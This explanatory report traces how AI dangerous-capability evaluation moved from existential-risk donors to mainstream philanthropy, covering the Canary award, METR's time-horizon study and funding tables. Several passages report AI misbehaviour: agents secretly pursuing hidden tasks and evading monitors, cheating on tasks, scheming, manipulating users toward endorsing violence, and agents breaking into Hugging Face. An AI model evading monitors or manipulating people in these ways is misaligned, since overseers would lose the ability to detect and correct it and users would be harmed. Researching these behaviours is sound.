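# How dangerous-capability evaluation of AI moved from effective altruist funding into mainstream philanthropy

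## What did the Audacious Project fund, and what came of it?

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a pathogen, whether or not it would. Donors worried about human extinction paid for much of the early work. In 2024 money also came through the Audacious Project, a collaborative best known for supporting other causes.

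The Audacious Project is a group of wealthy donors who review proposals together and decide separately what to give. It began in April 2018. TED, the nonprofit behind the TED talks, houses it, and The Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for charities and their donors, advises it. It takes up a new group of projects each year. In 2024 these included Canary, a joint project of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small nonprofit that tests how far AI systems can act on their own, and RAND, a policy research institute more than 75 years old. METR describes the money as its "first institutional-scale funding".

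### How the collaborative chooses

More than 1,000 nonprofits propose ideas in each cycle, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Inside The Audacious Project* (2023). Some apply through an open form, while donors, partners and about 40 experts suggest others. The staff ask about 75 for a full application. Then, with Bridgespan's help, they check references, visit sites and examine each applicant's finances and strategy, while a panel of outside reviewers also assesses them. The Audacious Project's *FAQs* set a minimum annual budget of $2 million for applicants.

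Donors comment on a shortlist of about 20 projects. Anna Verghese, the executive director, has called this step a "barometer check", though it gives donors some say over who gets to pitch. Eight to ten projects go on as finalists. Staff and consultants help each finalist prepare a multi-year plan and a packet of documents for investors, and the finalist's leader records a TED-style talk. The donors then meet for two and a half days to watch the talks and make pledges.

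At that meeting, each donor decides, project by project, whether to give and how much. TED itself gives nothing. Every finalist receives some money, and a project's total is the sum of the pledges it attracts. Inside Philanthropy reports that the awards are always unrestricted and always run for more than one year. These arrangements make it hard to trace who funded the Canary award and how the money is spent.

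### The award to Canary

METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) put the total for Canary at approximately $38 million and METR's share at approximately $17 million. The other $21 million or so presumably went to RAND, the only other partner, but RAND's project page, *Canary*, gives no amount. METR covered autonomy, meaning what an AI system can do as an agent without supervision, while RAND covered misuse, especially whether a system could help someone carry out a biological attack.

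The partners aimed to make it possible by 2027 for any new AI system to undergo rigorous safety evaluation before release, according to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024). They planned to develop better tests, run them on actual systems, and pass the findings to policymakers.

The Audacious Project funded nine other projects that year, none of which deals with risks from AI. Food4Education cooks school meals in Kenya. The Great Barrier Reef Foundation works to protect coral, and Every Cure looks for new uses for existing drugs. The Equipo Argentino de Antropología Forense identifies the remains of people who disappeared under dictatorships and in wars. Inkomoko backs refugee entrepreneurs in Africa, MapBiomas charts changes in land use, and the Global Methane Hub funds cuts in methane emissions. Transcend Education and Scaling Safety work on American schools and public safety, respectively.

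The Audacious Project introduced dangerous-capability evaluation to donors who came to hear about causes such as school meals or coral. At the same session, they heard about AI agents from applicants Bridgespan had already vetted. Verghese told Inside Philanthropy that donors often arrive intending to fund one project and end up funding five. The sum was modest by the collaborative's standards. In 2023, its donors pledged more than $1 billion to ten projects, and the five awards Inside Philanthropy itemised from that round ranged from $47.5 million to $75 million.

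METR, RAND and the collaborative do not say which donors funded Canary. METR's announcement names some of the collaborative's members: the Gates Foundation, ELMA Philanthropies, Emerson Collective, MacKenzie Scott, the Skoll Foundation and the Valhalla Foundation. Donors opt in to each project separately, so any of these members may or may not have contributed. The full list of partners in The Audacious Project's *A collaborative Approach to funding big ideas* does not identify the donors either, because it also includes people and organisations that helped to find or vet projects, such as Bridgespan.

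*MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, from the grant-seekers' database Impala, lists three sources of grants to METR in 2024: the Alignment Research Center, where METR began; Founders Pledge; and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. None of the three is an Audacious partner, but community foundations commonly pass on money from donors who can remain anonymous, so an Audacious donor could be the source of one of these grants.

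Because of this gap, it is unclear whether mainstream philanthropy, meaning donors known for other causes, took up this work in 2024. Most of the collaborative's wealth comes from technology and investing. Canary's backers may have been members who had worried about AI for years, or global-health donors new to the subject. The FAQs also mention commitments from the public, so some of the money may have come from outside the collaborative. A selection process built for causes like school meals did accept a dangerous-capability proposal, and donors who saw it there pledged $38 million.

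Neither the partners nor the collaborative has said how long the Canary grant runs, and the 2027 target is the only hint. For the 2023 projects, Inside Philanthropy reported terms of five to seven years. If METR's $17 million had to last from late 2024 through 2027, it came to a little over $5 million a year; over seven years it would be about $2.4 million a year. Impala puts METR's 2025 spending at $8.2 million and its revenue at $13.6 million. Over either term, the award was a large part of METR's budget but well short of all of it. In late 2025 METR was already asking for more, about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026.

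### The time-horizon study

METR's best-known work since the award is a way to express an AI system's ability as a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it in March 2025, five months after the announcement. METR wanted a number that meant something outside the test. AI benchmark scores were climbing fast, yet according to the paper, the same systems could not reliably do even the work of a remote assistant. They seemed to struggle less with single steps than with stringing many steps together, so METR measured how long a task a model could complete.

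The first step was to time people on a set of tasks. METR collected about 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It hired professionals in those fields, with about five years of experience on average, gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asked them to work as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the length is two hours. Where METR had no reliable timings, it used expert estimates.

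To evaluate a model, METR's staff now begin with elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's best performance. They try the model on a small separate set of tasks and choose the software that will give it tools and manage its work. Then they run it six times on each task in the main set, roughly a thousand runs in all, and check suspicious successes by hand for cheating. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

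METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human length of the task. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which comes to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, k is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the quantity of interest. When t equals h, p is one half. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. Take an imaginary model with a horizon of one hour and k equal to 1: it would succeed at 80% of fifteen-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, would then be fifteen minutes.

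How long a task took people was a good predictor of whether a model would succeed at it. The models of early 2025 almost never failed at tasks that took people less than four minutes, and they succeeded less than a tenth of the time at tasks that took more than about four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models released from 2019 onwards had doubled about every seven months, which is roughly a thousandfold increase over six years. An exponential curve fitted the data closely, and better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

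METR's time horizons are easy to misread. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it posts current results, METR explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on newcomers with no background in the project, and someone who knew the code would be quicker. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Agents did worse on messier ones, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work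 as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

The chart spread anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's critique, *Against the METR graph*. Transformer also cites Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who wrote in 2025 that many people first encountered the argument for AI's importance through METR's benchmark.

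### Running out of long tasks

Once a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, there are too few failures to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. METR reached this point within a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more grew from 14 to 31. The larger set narrowed the error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. With the new set, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023, much faster than the trend from 2019.

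The larger set helped only briefly. By the end of February it was nearly saturated too, as METR acknowledged in its *Progress Report December* (2026), and this made individual results less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the 12 hours literally, but she concluded that her January forecast had been much too cautious. Choices of method also began to affect the results more. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but barely changed those of older ones, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any figure above 16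 hours was unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the rebuilt version on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks far longer than any in the old set, as well as open-ended tasks that bear on whether AI could take over AI research and whose answers no program can check. On the checkable tasks, the horizon has kept growing exponentially. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, gives a horizon of about a human working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

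Models have done less well on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their evaluation designs have improved, however. METR graded those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below" it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, still expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The scores depend on human opinion, and a grade of "borderline" does not convert into hours.

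Outsiders have since tested the chart in two different ways. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the human timings, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons changed more. Counting the people who tried and failed raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The reanalysis could not test whether METR's stronger professionals took on the harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time could also be wrong.

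In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) challenges what the horizon represents by comparing horizons on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google have published on how AI handles real work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-scale horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios call for some caution because Naam estimated the METR-scale horizons from a separate index of AI capability instead of using METR's own measurements. But the direction of the gap is hardly in dispute, since OpenAI itself reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original set.

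For dangerous-capability evaluation, the trend is the more reliable part of the result. It is good evidence that models' ability to carry out long, checkable technical tasks is growing very fast, but much weaker evidence of how a given model would do on a long real-world project, harmless or not.

### METR's other work after the award

Besides measuring time horizons, METR studied whether AI speeds up real programmers. In a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed the developers down, although they believed the tools had sped them up. METR then began a larger trial with around 40 developers, described in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). By February 2026, METR had concluded that newer models do save time, but that the trial could no longer measure how much. Some developers declined to take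 part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the data understated the gain. Many also ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task a poor measure of the time saved.

METR also studied monitoring, in which one AI model watches another. In one experiment, an agent worked on an ordinary software task while secretly attempting a second, and a monitor tried to detect the secret task. Monitors did much better when they could read the agent's reasoning. Models with longer time horizons were better at both monitoring and evading monitors, so METR hopes to learn how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches. METR also published a dataset of model behaviour that undermines evaluations, which Britain's AI Security Institute has used to compare monitors.

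The tests of models before release came closest to Canary's stated aim. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and then GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which launched in November 2025, and these tests grew into wider risk assessments of whole companies. The 2027 target covers "any new AI system", and METR cannot meet it alone. It cites limited capacity and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record. In the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had all been released but had no published time horizon.

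### RAND's part

RAND's work on Canary is harder to trace. RAND says its part of the project is to build methods for evaluating models before deployment, with an emphasis on biosecurity, and to share results so that developers and policymakers can anticipate misuse. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, has called Canary the first project to apply the institute's approach to frontier systems, the most capable AI models, "while still in development". But RAND does not attribute any particular report to Canary on its project page, so readers cannot tell which of its publications on AI and biological risk belong to the project. Some of that work came before the award. The Audacious Project cited RAND's research on biological misuse as part of the case for the award, and said the research had already informed decisions at several AI companies.

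RAND's work also has mixed funding. RAND lists the Audacious commitment first, followed by its own discretionary research funds and collaborations with partners. Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of AI safety, has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good by evidence and reasoning. The foundation separately gave RAND $6 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He assigned it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Nothing links that gift to Canary in particular, but it means a funder concerned with existential risk (human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe) was supporting RAND's wider work on technology and security in the same period as the mainstream collaborative.

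### Tracing the money

METR said in 2024 that it would use its share to develop and deploy methods for assessing whether frontier systems can act as autonomous agents, and to help companies and governments run the tests. The time-horizon study and the pre-release tests fit that description. In *Why donate?*, METR credits donations for work including the time-horizon study, the developer trial, and a report on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside AI companies. It thanks its donors collectively and does not attribute any study to a particular donor.

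A stricter attribution may not be possible, because unrestricted money is pooled with other donations in the general budget. The timing gives only a rough idea of what the grant paid for. Five months is a short time in which to hire professionals, time them on scores of tasks and write up the results, so METR had probably begun the study before it announced the grant. The award's most likely effect on that paper was to let METR finish it and plan the next one without first raising money. Audacious money could have covered more of the cost of the developer trials, the monitoring research and the longer task sets, which came later, but by then METR had other sources too.

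Even that much is not possible for RAND, since there is no named output to start from. The Audacious Project says that funded projects regularly update donors and the public on their milestones, but the section for updates on its Canary page is empty.

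## Who pays for the work now?

METR depends almost entirely on donations. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which draws on METR's tax filing, reports revenue of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million for 2024, the year of the Canary award. Impala wrongly lists these figures under 2025. Contributions made up 99.7% of the revenue, and the rest was about $36,000 of investment income. METR reported no revenue from selling services.

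METR's total revenue for 2024 was less than its $17 million share of Canary, so it cannot have recorded the entire award as revenue that year. It finished the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at its 2024 rate of spending. Its surplus for the year was exactly the same amount, so METR began 2024 with no net assets as a separate charity. The filing gives only totals, so the funders' names have to come from METR itself.

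### METR's list of supporters

METR thanks 17 supporters on its website, nearly all by name, and "many others", but gives no amounts. The list includes foundations, public bodies, individuals and funds that pass on other people's money, so the number of mainstream donors depends on how one classifies them.

The table below groups funders by who chooses the grants and what they funded before AI. A fund whose managers work mainly on existential risk, or follow effective altruism, is listed under existential risk and effective altruism even if some of its donors care more about other causes. This group includes Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A foundation counts as established if it has given to other causes for decades. Newer foundations funded with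 technology money form a separate group.

| Kind of supporter | Name on METR's list | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Established foundations | Pew Charitable Trusts | An oil fortune; opinion research, ocean conservation |
| | Packard Foundation | The Hewlett-Packard fortune; conservation, reproductive health, children |
| Technology foundations | Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt; scientific research |
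| | Sijbrandij Foundation | Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab |
| | Expa.org | Charitable arm of Expa, a company that starts and backs startups |
| Individuals | People from Jane Street | A trading firm |
| | David Farhi, Dylan Field, Steve Newman, Geoff Ralston | An AI researcher and three technology entrepreneurs |
| Existential-risk and effective altruist channels | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's money |
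| | Longview Philanthropy | Pooled funds and advice to large donors |
| | Effektiv Spenden | A German effective altruist donation platform |
| Government | AI Security Institute | British government |
| | European AI Office | A contract, which METR lists separately from its donors |
| Not sorted | The Audacious Project | Canary's donors remain anonymous |
| | Astralis Foundation, LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation | METR identifies them only as foundations |

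Packard is hard to classify because its money also came from computers. It sits beside Pew because of its record since the 1960s, but if the groups were based on where the fortune came from, Packard would drop to the next one and leave Pew alone at the top. Schmidt Sciences could move up, because it funds many kinds of science and does not organise its giving around extinction, which fits the usual meaning of mainstream philanthropy. But Eric Schmidt took a close interest in AI long before METR existed, so the foundation hardly came to the subject from outside.

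Individual donors are even harder to classify. Knowing that someone works at a trading firm or founded a software company does not reveal whether they give because they fear human extinction. Some may be existential-risk donors who give directly.

METR also receives government money. It lists the AI Security Institute among its donors, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance. METR says the European contract is a small part of its income. Those payments presumably began after 2024, since METR reported no service revenue for that year. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses their models for free.

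The list is also incomplete. It omits Founders Pledge, which made grants to METR in 2024, according to Impala, and Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

### What the names are worth

The Audacious Project is the only supporter for which METR has announced a sum. No figure has surfaced for its grants from Pew, Packard, Schmidt Sciences or the Sijbrandij Foundation, the names that make its list of supporters look mainstream. The 2024 tax filing doesn't name donors, and even if it did, it would miss any foundation that first gave in 2025 or 2026, which the current list may include.

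The projects in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include benchmarks for AI agents and cybersecurity, and tests designed to draw out deception. The programme put about $10 million into 27 projects in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. Most of this is academic research, not testing of a company's newest model before release.

Funders focused on existential risk publish much more about their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended $3.247 million for the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR. Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) records $1.401 million for the same team in July 2023. The institute, which campaigns on existential risk, also gives through the fund's rounds, so the $1.401 million may be part of the $3.247 million.

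Tallinn's support then shrank and recovered. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $204,000 for METR in 2024, about 1.5% of METR's revenue that year. It lists $548,000 for 2025 and $2.2 million for 2026, but most of the money in those two years depends on what other people give.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a matching pledge, under which Tallinn adds a fixed multiple of whatever outside donors give, up to a ceiling. METR's pledge for 2025 had a ceiling of $428,000. To collect it all, METR would need $428,000 from others at a rate of one to one, about $143,000 at three to one, or $856,000 at one half to one. Applicants who accepted such pledges got a better score in the fund's selection process. One stated aim of the arrangement is to diversify the funding landscape, so an existential-risk donor may have paid for some of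 the growth in METR's donor base.

The selection process draws on a range of opinion. In 2025 twelve recommenders worked in three groups: a main group with no particular focus, one concerned with fairness and one concerned with freedom. Each recommender estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each of them. METR's $548,000 all came from Tallinn. The freedom group's estimates accounted for $265,000 of it, the main group's for $192,000 and the fairness group's for $15,000, while an average of everyone's estimates accounted for the other $76,000.

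Longview was also an early funder of METR, with a grant of $220,000. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, notes that Longview funded METR before it became independent, and that in July 2023 METR could have used millions of dollars more over the next 18 months.

Longview has since become much larger. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the private fund of that name raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. Longview shares its report on those payments only with people considering gifts of more than $100,000, so others can't tell how much of the money went to evaluators.

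Longview also runs a fund that anyone can join. It received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered METR alone more than that, with money from one man. METR also receives small gifts through the donation site Every.org, where it tells readers on the page *METR* that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. These gifts may help METR's reputation, but they do not pay for many engineers.

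### Who funds the other evaluators

Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in the main 2024 and 2025 rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the 2026 round, he and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, jointly funded many of the grants. Moskovitz's fortune is also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists each man's contribution separately.

The table covers METR and six other organisations that test AI systems or work on how to test them. SecureBio studies whether AI could help someone cause biological harm. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. FAR.AI tries to break models' safeguards, and Palisade Research studies hacking and deception. Epoch AI tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, while the EvalEval Coalition works on how evaluators report their results.

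| Organisation | Tallinn | Tallinn, if others give | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | none |
| SecureBio | $31,000 | none | $896,000 |
| Apollo Research | $9,000 | none | $306,000 |
| FAR.AI | $7,000 | $97,000 | $771,000 |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | none | $1,360,000 |
| Epoch AI | $104,000 | none | $542,000 |
| EvalEval Coalition | $38,000 | $279,000 | $243,000 |

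Excluding METR, Moskovitz provided about $4.1 million of the $5.2 million offered, or four-fifths. Without his money, SecureBio would have received $31,000 from the round and Apollo $9,000, though Tallinn might then have given more to both. In 2025, when Tallinn was the only donor, he gave SecureBio $754,000.

The fund's grants are only part of these organisations' income, but the other grants that are public often trace back to the same people. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.12 million for Palisade in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*, which reproduces Coefficient's grant records. Tallinn's fund offered Palisade up to $1.13 million that year, mostly in matching pledges. Open Philanthropy also gave SecureBio $37,000 to improve AI benchmarks, much less than SecureBio received from Moskovitz through Tallinn's fund in 2026.

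In addition to its own grants, SecureBio receives large sums from the fund on behalf of SecureDNA, including $1.5 million in 2025. SecureDNA screens orders for synthetic DNA and does not test AI models, so counting that money as evaluation funding makes the field look considerably richer than it is.

### A fund with company money in it

In October 2023, a year before the Canary award, four AI companies and a few philanthropists committed more than $10 million to a new fund, largely for dangerous-capability evaluation. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, published by the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists the funders as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Tallinn. The Forum said the fund would mainly support new evaluations and red teaming (deliberate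 attempts to make a model misbehave) to test for "potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier systems".

This makes Packard one of the earliest mainstream foundations with a documented commitment to the work, and its commitment came before the Audacious Project's. The Forum has not said how much each donor gave. If all eight had given equally, Packard's share of $10 million would have been $1.25 million.

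The fund made its first grants in 2024. In December 2025 it announced 11 more, chosen from over 100 proposals and worth more than $5 million in total. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several established evaluators. SecureBio received money to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, Apollo to build monitors that detect scheming from a model's outward behaviour, and FAR.AI to measure the gap between attackers and safeguards.

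Universities and firms received grants too. Researchers at the University of Illinois are assessing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can use a computer, and a team at Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cyber operations with and without AI. Not all of the 11 projects are evaluations. The California Institute of Technology, for instance, is building a system to detect biological threats that imitate natural proteins. METR is not among the grantees and would not have accepted a grant, because it refuses money from AI companies.

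The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, now manages the fund directly. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it until June 2025, when the institute announced its own closure. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems. The Forum still describes it as a $10 million-plus fund, as it did in 2023, and the second round alone used up around half of that. The fund has been a useful extra source of money for SecureBio and Apollo, but with an average grant of a little under half a million dollars, it is unlikely to keep an evaluator going for long.

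### Founders Pledge's grants of early 2026

Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to donate part of what they make when they sell their companies. Its advice follows effective altruist methods, so it belongs with Longview among the effective altruist funders, although many of its donors made their names in business. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants from Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and its members, worth about $1.16 million in total. Three of the grants, totaling $763,000, went to evaluation.

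FAR.AI received the largest grant, $500,000, to test whether AI models manipulate people. It had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused direct requests for the same material. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force on AI manipulation. Both projects were to supply the European AI Office with tests before it gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.

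The third grant, $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard. The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers run it under different conditions without recording what they were. EvalEval, which has about 400 members, built a common format for recording results, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted it.

Only part of this work fits a strict definition of dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, whether or not it would. FAR.AI's Gemini result measured the model's willingness, by how often it went along with a harmful request. Tests of how persuasive models are would come closer to the definition. EvalEval's format is useful for every kind of evaluation.

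The other two grants supported the institutions around evaluation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety policy, including its AI Security Institute. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations that work on AI and biosecurity.

### Where the large foundations went instead

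Established foundations have committed far larger sums than these to AI, but mostly for other reasons. According to the grants database Granted AI, ten of them, including the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI. This five-year, $500 million programme aims to give people a stake in the future of AI. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the foundations' pooled fund, which covers five areas, including democratic rights and access to AI in education.

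Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, about twelve times what METR spent in 2024. Some of it may reach people who test AI models, since the phrase "a stake in the future of AI" is broad enough to include their work. But the founders did not build the programme around severe harm from powerful models. Packard supports METR, helped to start the AI Safety Fund and belongs to Humanity AI, so a foundation can take up dangerous-capability evaluation without giving up the older concerns. The relative sizes of Packard's three commitments are unknown.

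The Hewlett Foundation has moved closer to the subject. In July 2026 it announced an initiative on emerging technology and security that aims to give $100 million through 2031 (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). The initiative covers international rules, risks from biotechnology and quantum computing, and the defence of power grids, hospitals and other essential systems against AI-enabled threats. Hewlett had already announced $10 million in exploratory grants in February, to recipients such as Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, and planned another $10 million before the end of the year.

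None of Hewlett's three priorities for this money mentions testing AI models, and the two recipients it names are policy and security institutes, though an evaluator such as SecureBio could make a reasonable case for some of the funding. Hewlett is following the example of its own Cyber Initiative, which spent a decade helping to establish cyber policy as a field. So far, Hewlett appears to be a mainstream foundation that takes AI misuse seriously but has not chosen evaluation as its way of addressing it.

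### Coefficient Giving's share

Coefficient Giving still gives far more to AI safety than any other funder. Its published grants came to roughly $400 million in 2025, compared with about $60 million that Longview directed and $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Those figures cover everything from theoretical research to policy work and training for newcomers. Coefficient does not publish a total for dangerous-capability evaluation, so its share of that field has to be worked out from individual grants.

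The biggest grant is to Redwood Research, a nonprofit best known for its work on AI control, meaning ways to stop an AI system doing damage even if it tries to. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Much of Redwood's research is not capability testing, so the whole grant can't be counted as evaluation money. Still, it is nearly as large as the whole Canary award and slightly larger than the $34.3 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 across nearly 90 applications.

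Coefficient also funds RAND. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists a $10 million grant from September 2025, in addition to the earlier $6 million to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president. Tallinn's fund recommended about $1 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center in the same year. RAND is much older than the existential-risk movement and gets most of its income elsewhere, but Coefficient now supports its AI testing work, covering about half of RAND's presumed share of Canary.

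### Many kinds of donor, few large ones

More kinds of donor are now willing to be named as supporters of the work. In 2023 the known backers of METR's predecessor were Tallinn's fund, the Future of Life Institute and Longview, all concerned mainly with catastrophic risk. METR's backers now include the British government, two of the best-known general foundations in the United States, and several donors whose wealth comes from technology.

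Depth depends on which funders' departure would hurt, and here METR differs from the rest of the field. Losing the Audacious money would hurt METR most. If the grant runs through 2027, it averages more than 60% of METR's 2024 spending per year. Tallinn's offer for 2026 is a distant second at $2.2 million, about a seventh of the $15 million METR was seeking for its three lines of work that year. Whether METR's funding has moved beyond existential-risk donors therefore depends heavily on who Canary's unnamed donors were and how much Pew and Packard gave.

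Coefficient's grants to Redwood, to RAND for evaluation and to Palisade, together with what Moskovitz gave through Tallinn's fund to the six organisations in the table, come to about $52 million, nearly all of it from Moskovitz's fortune. The AI Safety Fund has raised about a fifth as much from eight donors, four of them AI companies, and has spent much of it. Even funding channels that look separate overlap. Tallinn is listed as a donor to the AI Safety Fund, and in 2024 his own fund gave Longview $1.2 million towards its running costs. Pew and Packard could both leave without visibly affecting Palisade or Redwood, but if Moskovitz left, several evaluators would have to find a new main donor. No established foundation has yet given any of those evaluators a publicly known grant on that scale.

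## Why did donors outside the existential-risk community take an interest?

Two early commitments from mainstream philanthropy have a date and a public explanation. In October 2023 four AI companies announced the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners, including the Packard Foundation. A year later METR announced the Audacious Project's award to Canary. METR also names Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences among its own supporters but gives no dates or reasons for their gifts, so any account of why such donors took an interest must rely mostly on the fund and the award.

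The fund is weaker evidence than it first appears. According to a footnote in the companies' joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), Packard intended to contribute but had not yet formally committed any money. It presumably committed money later, since the Forum now counts it among the fund's supporters.

The most likely explanations for the wider interest are public attention after ChatGPT, government endorsement, evidence of biological and cyber risks, the appeal of measurement, and recruitment by existing funders. Some of these came too late to explain the early commitments.

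| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March to May 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, and the heads of AI companies sign a statement on extinction risk |
| July 2023 | AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| October 2023 | AI companies and philanthropists announce the AI Safety Fund |
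| November 2023 | Britain and the United States launch AI safety institutes |
| October 2024 | METR announces the award to Canary |
| April 2025 | Researchers publish the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on troubleshooting virology lab work |
| October 2025 | Coefficient Giving appeals for new funders |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |

### Public attention after ChatGPT

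*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic study by Campos and Schiff, dates the entry into the mainstream of the small community of donors and organisations trying to prevent AI catastrophes to the release of ChatGPT. Before then, they write, most of the people discussing AI were specialists. Afterwards the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the statement on extinction kept the subject in the news for months.

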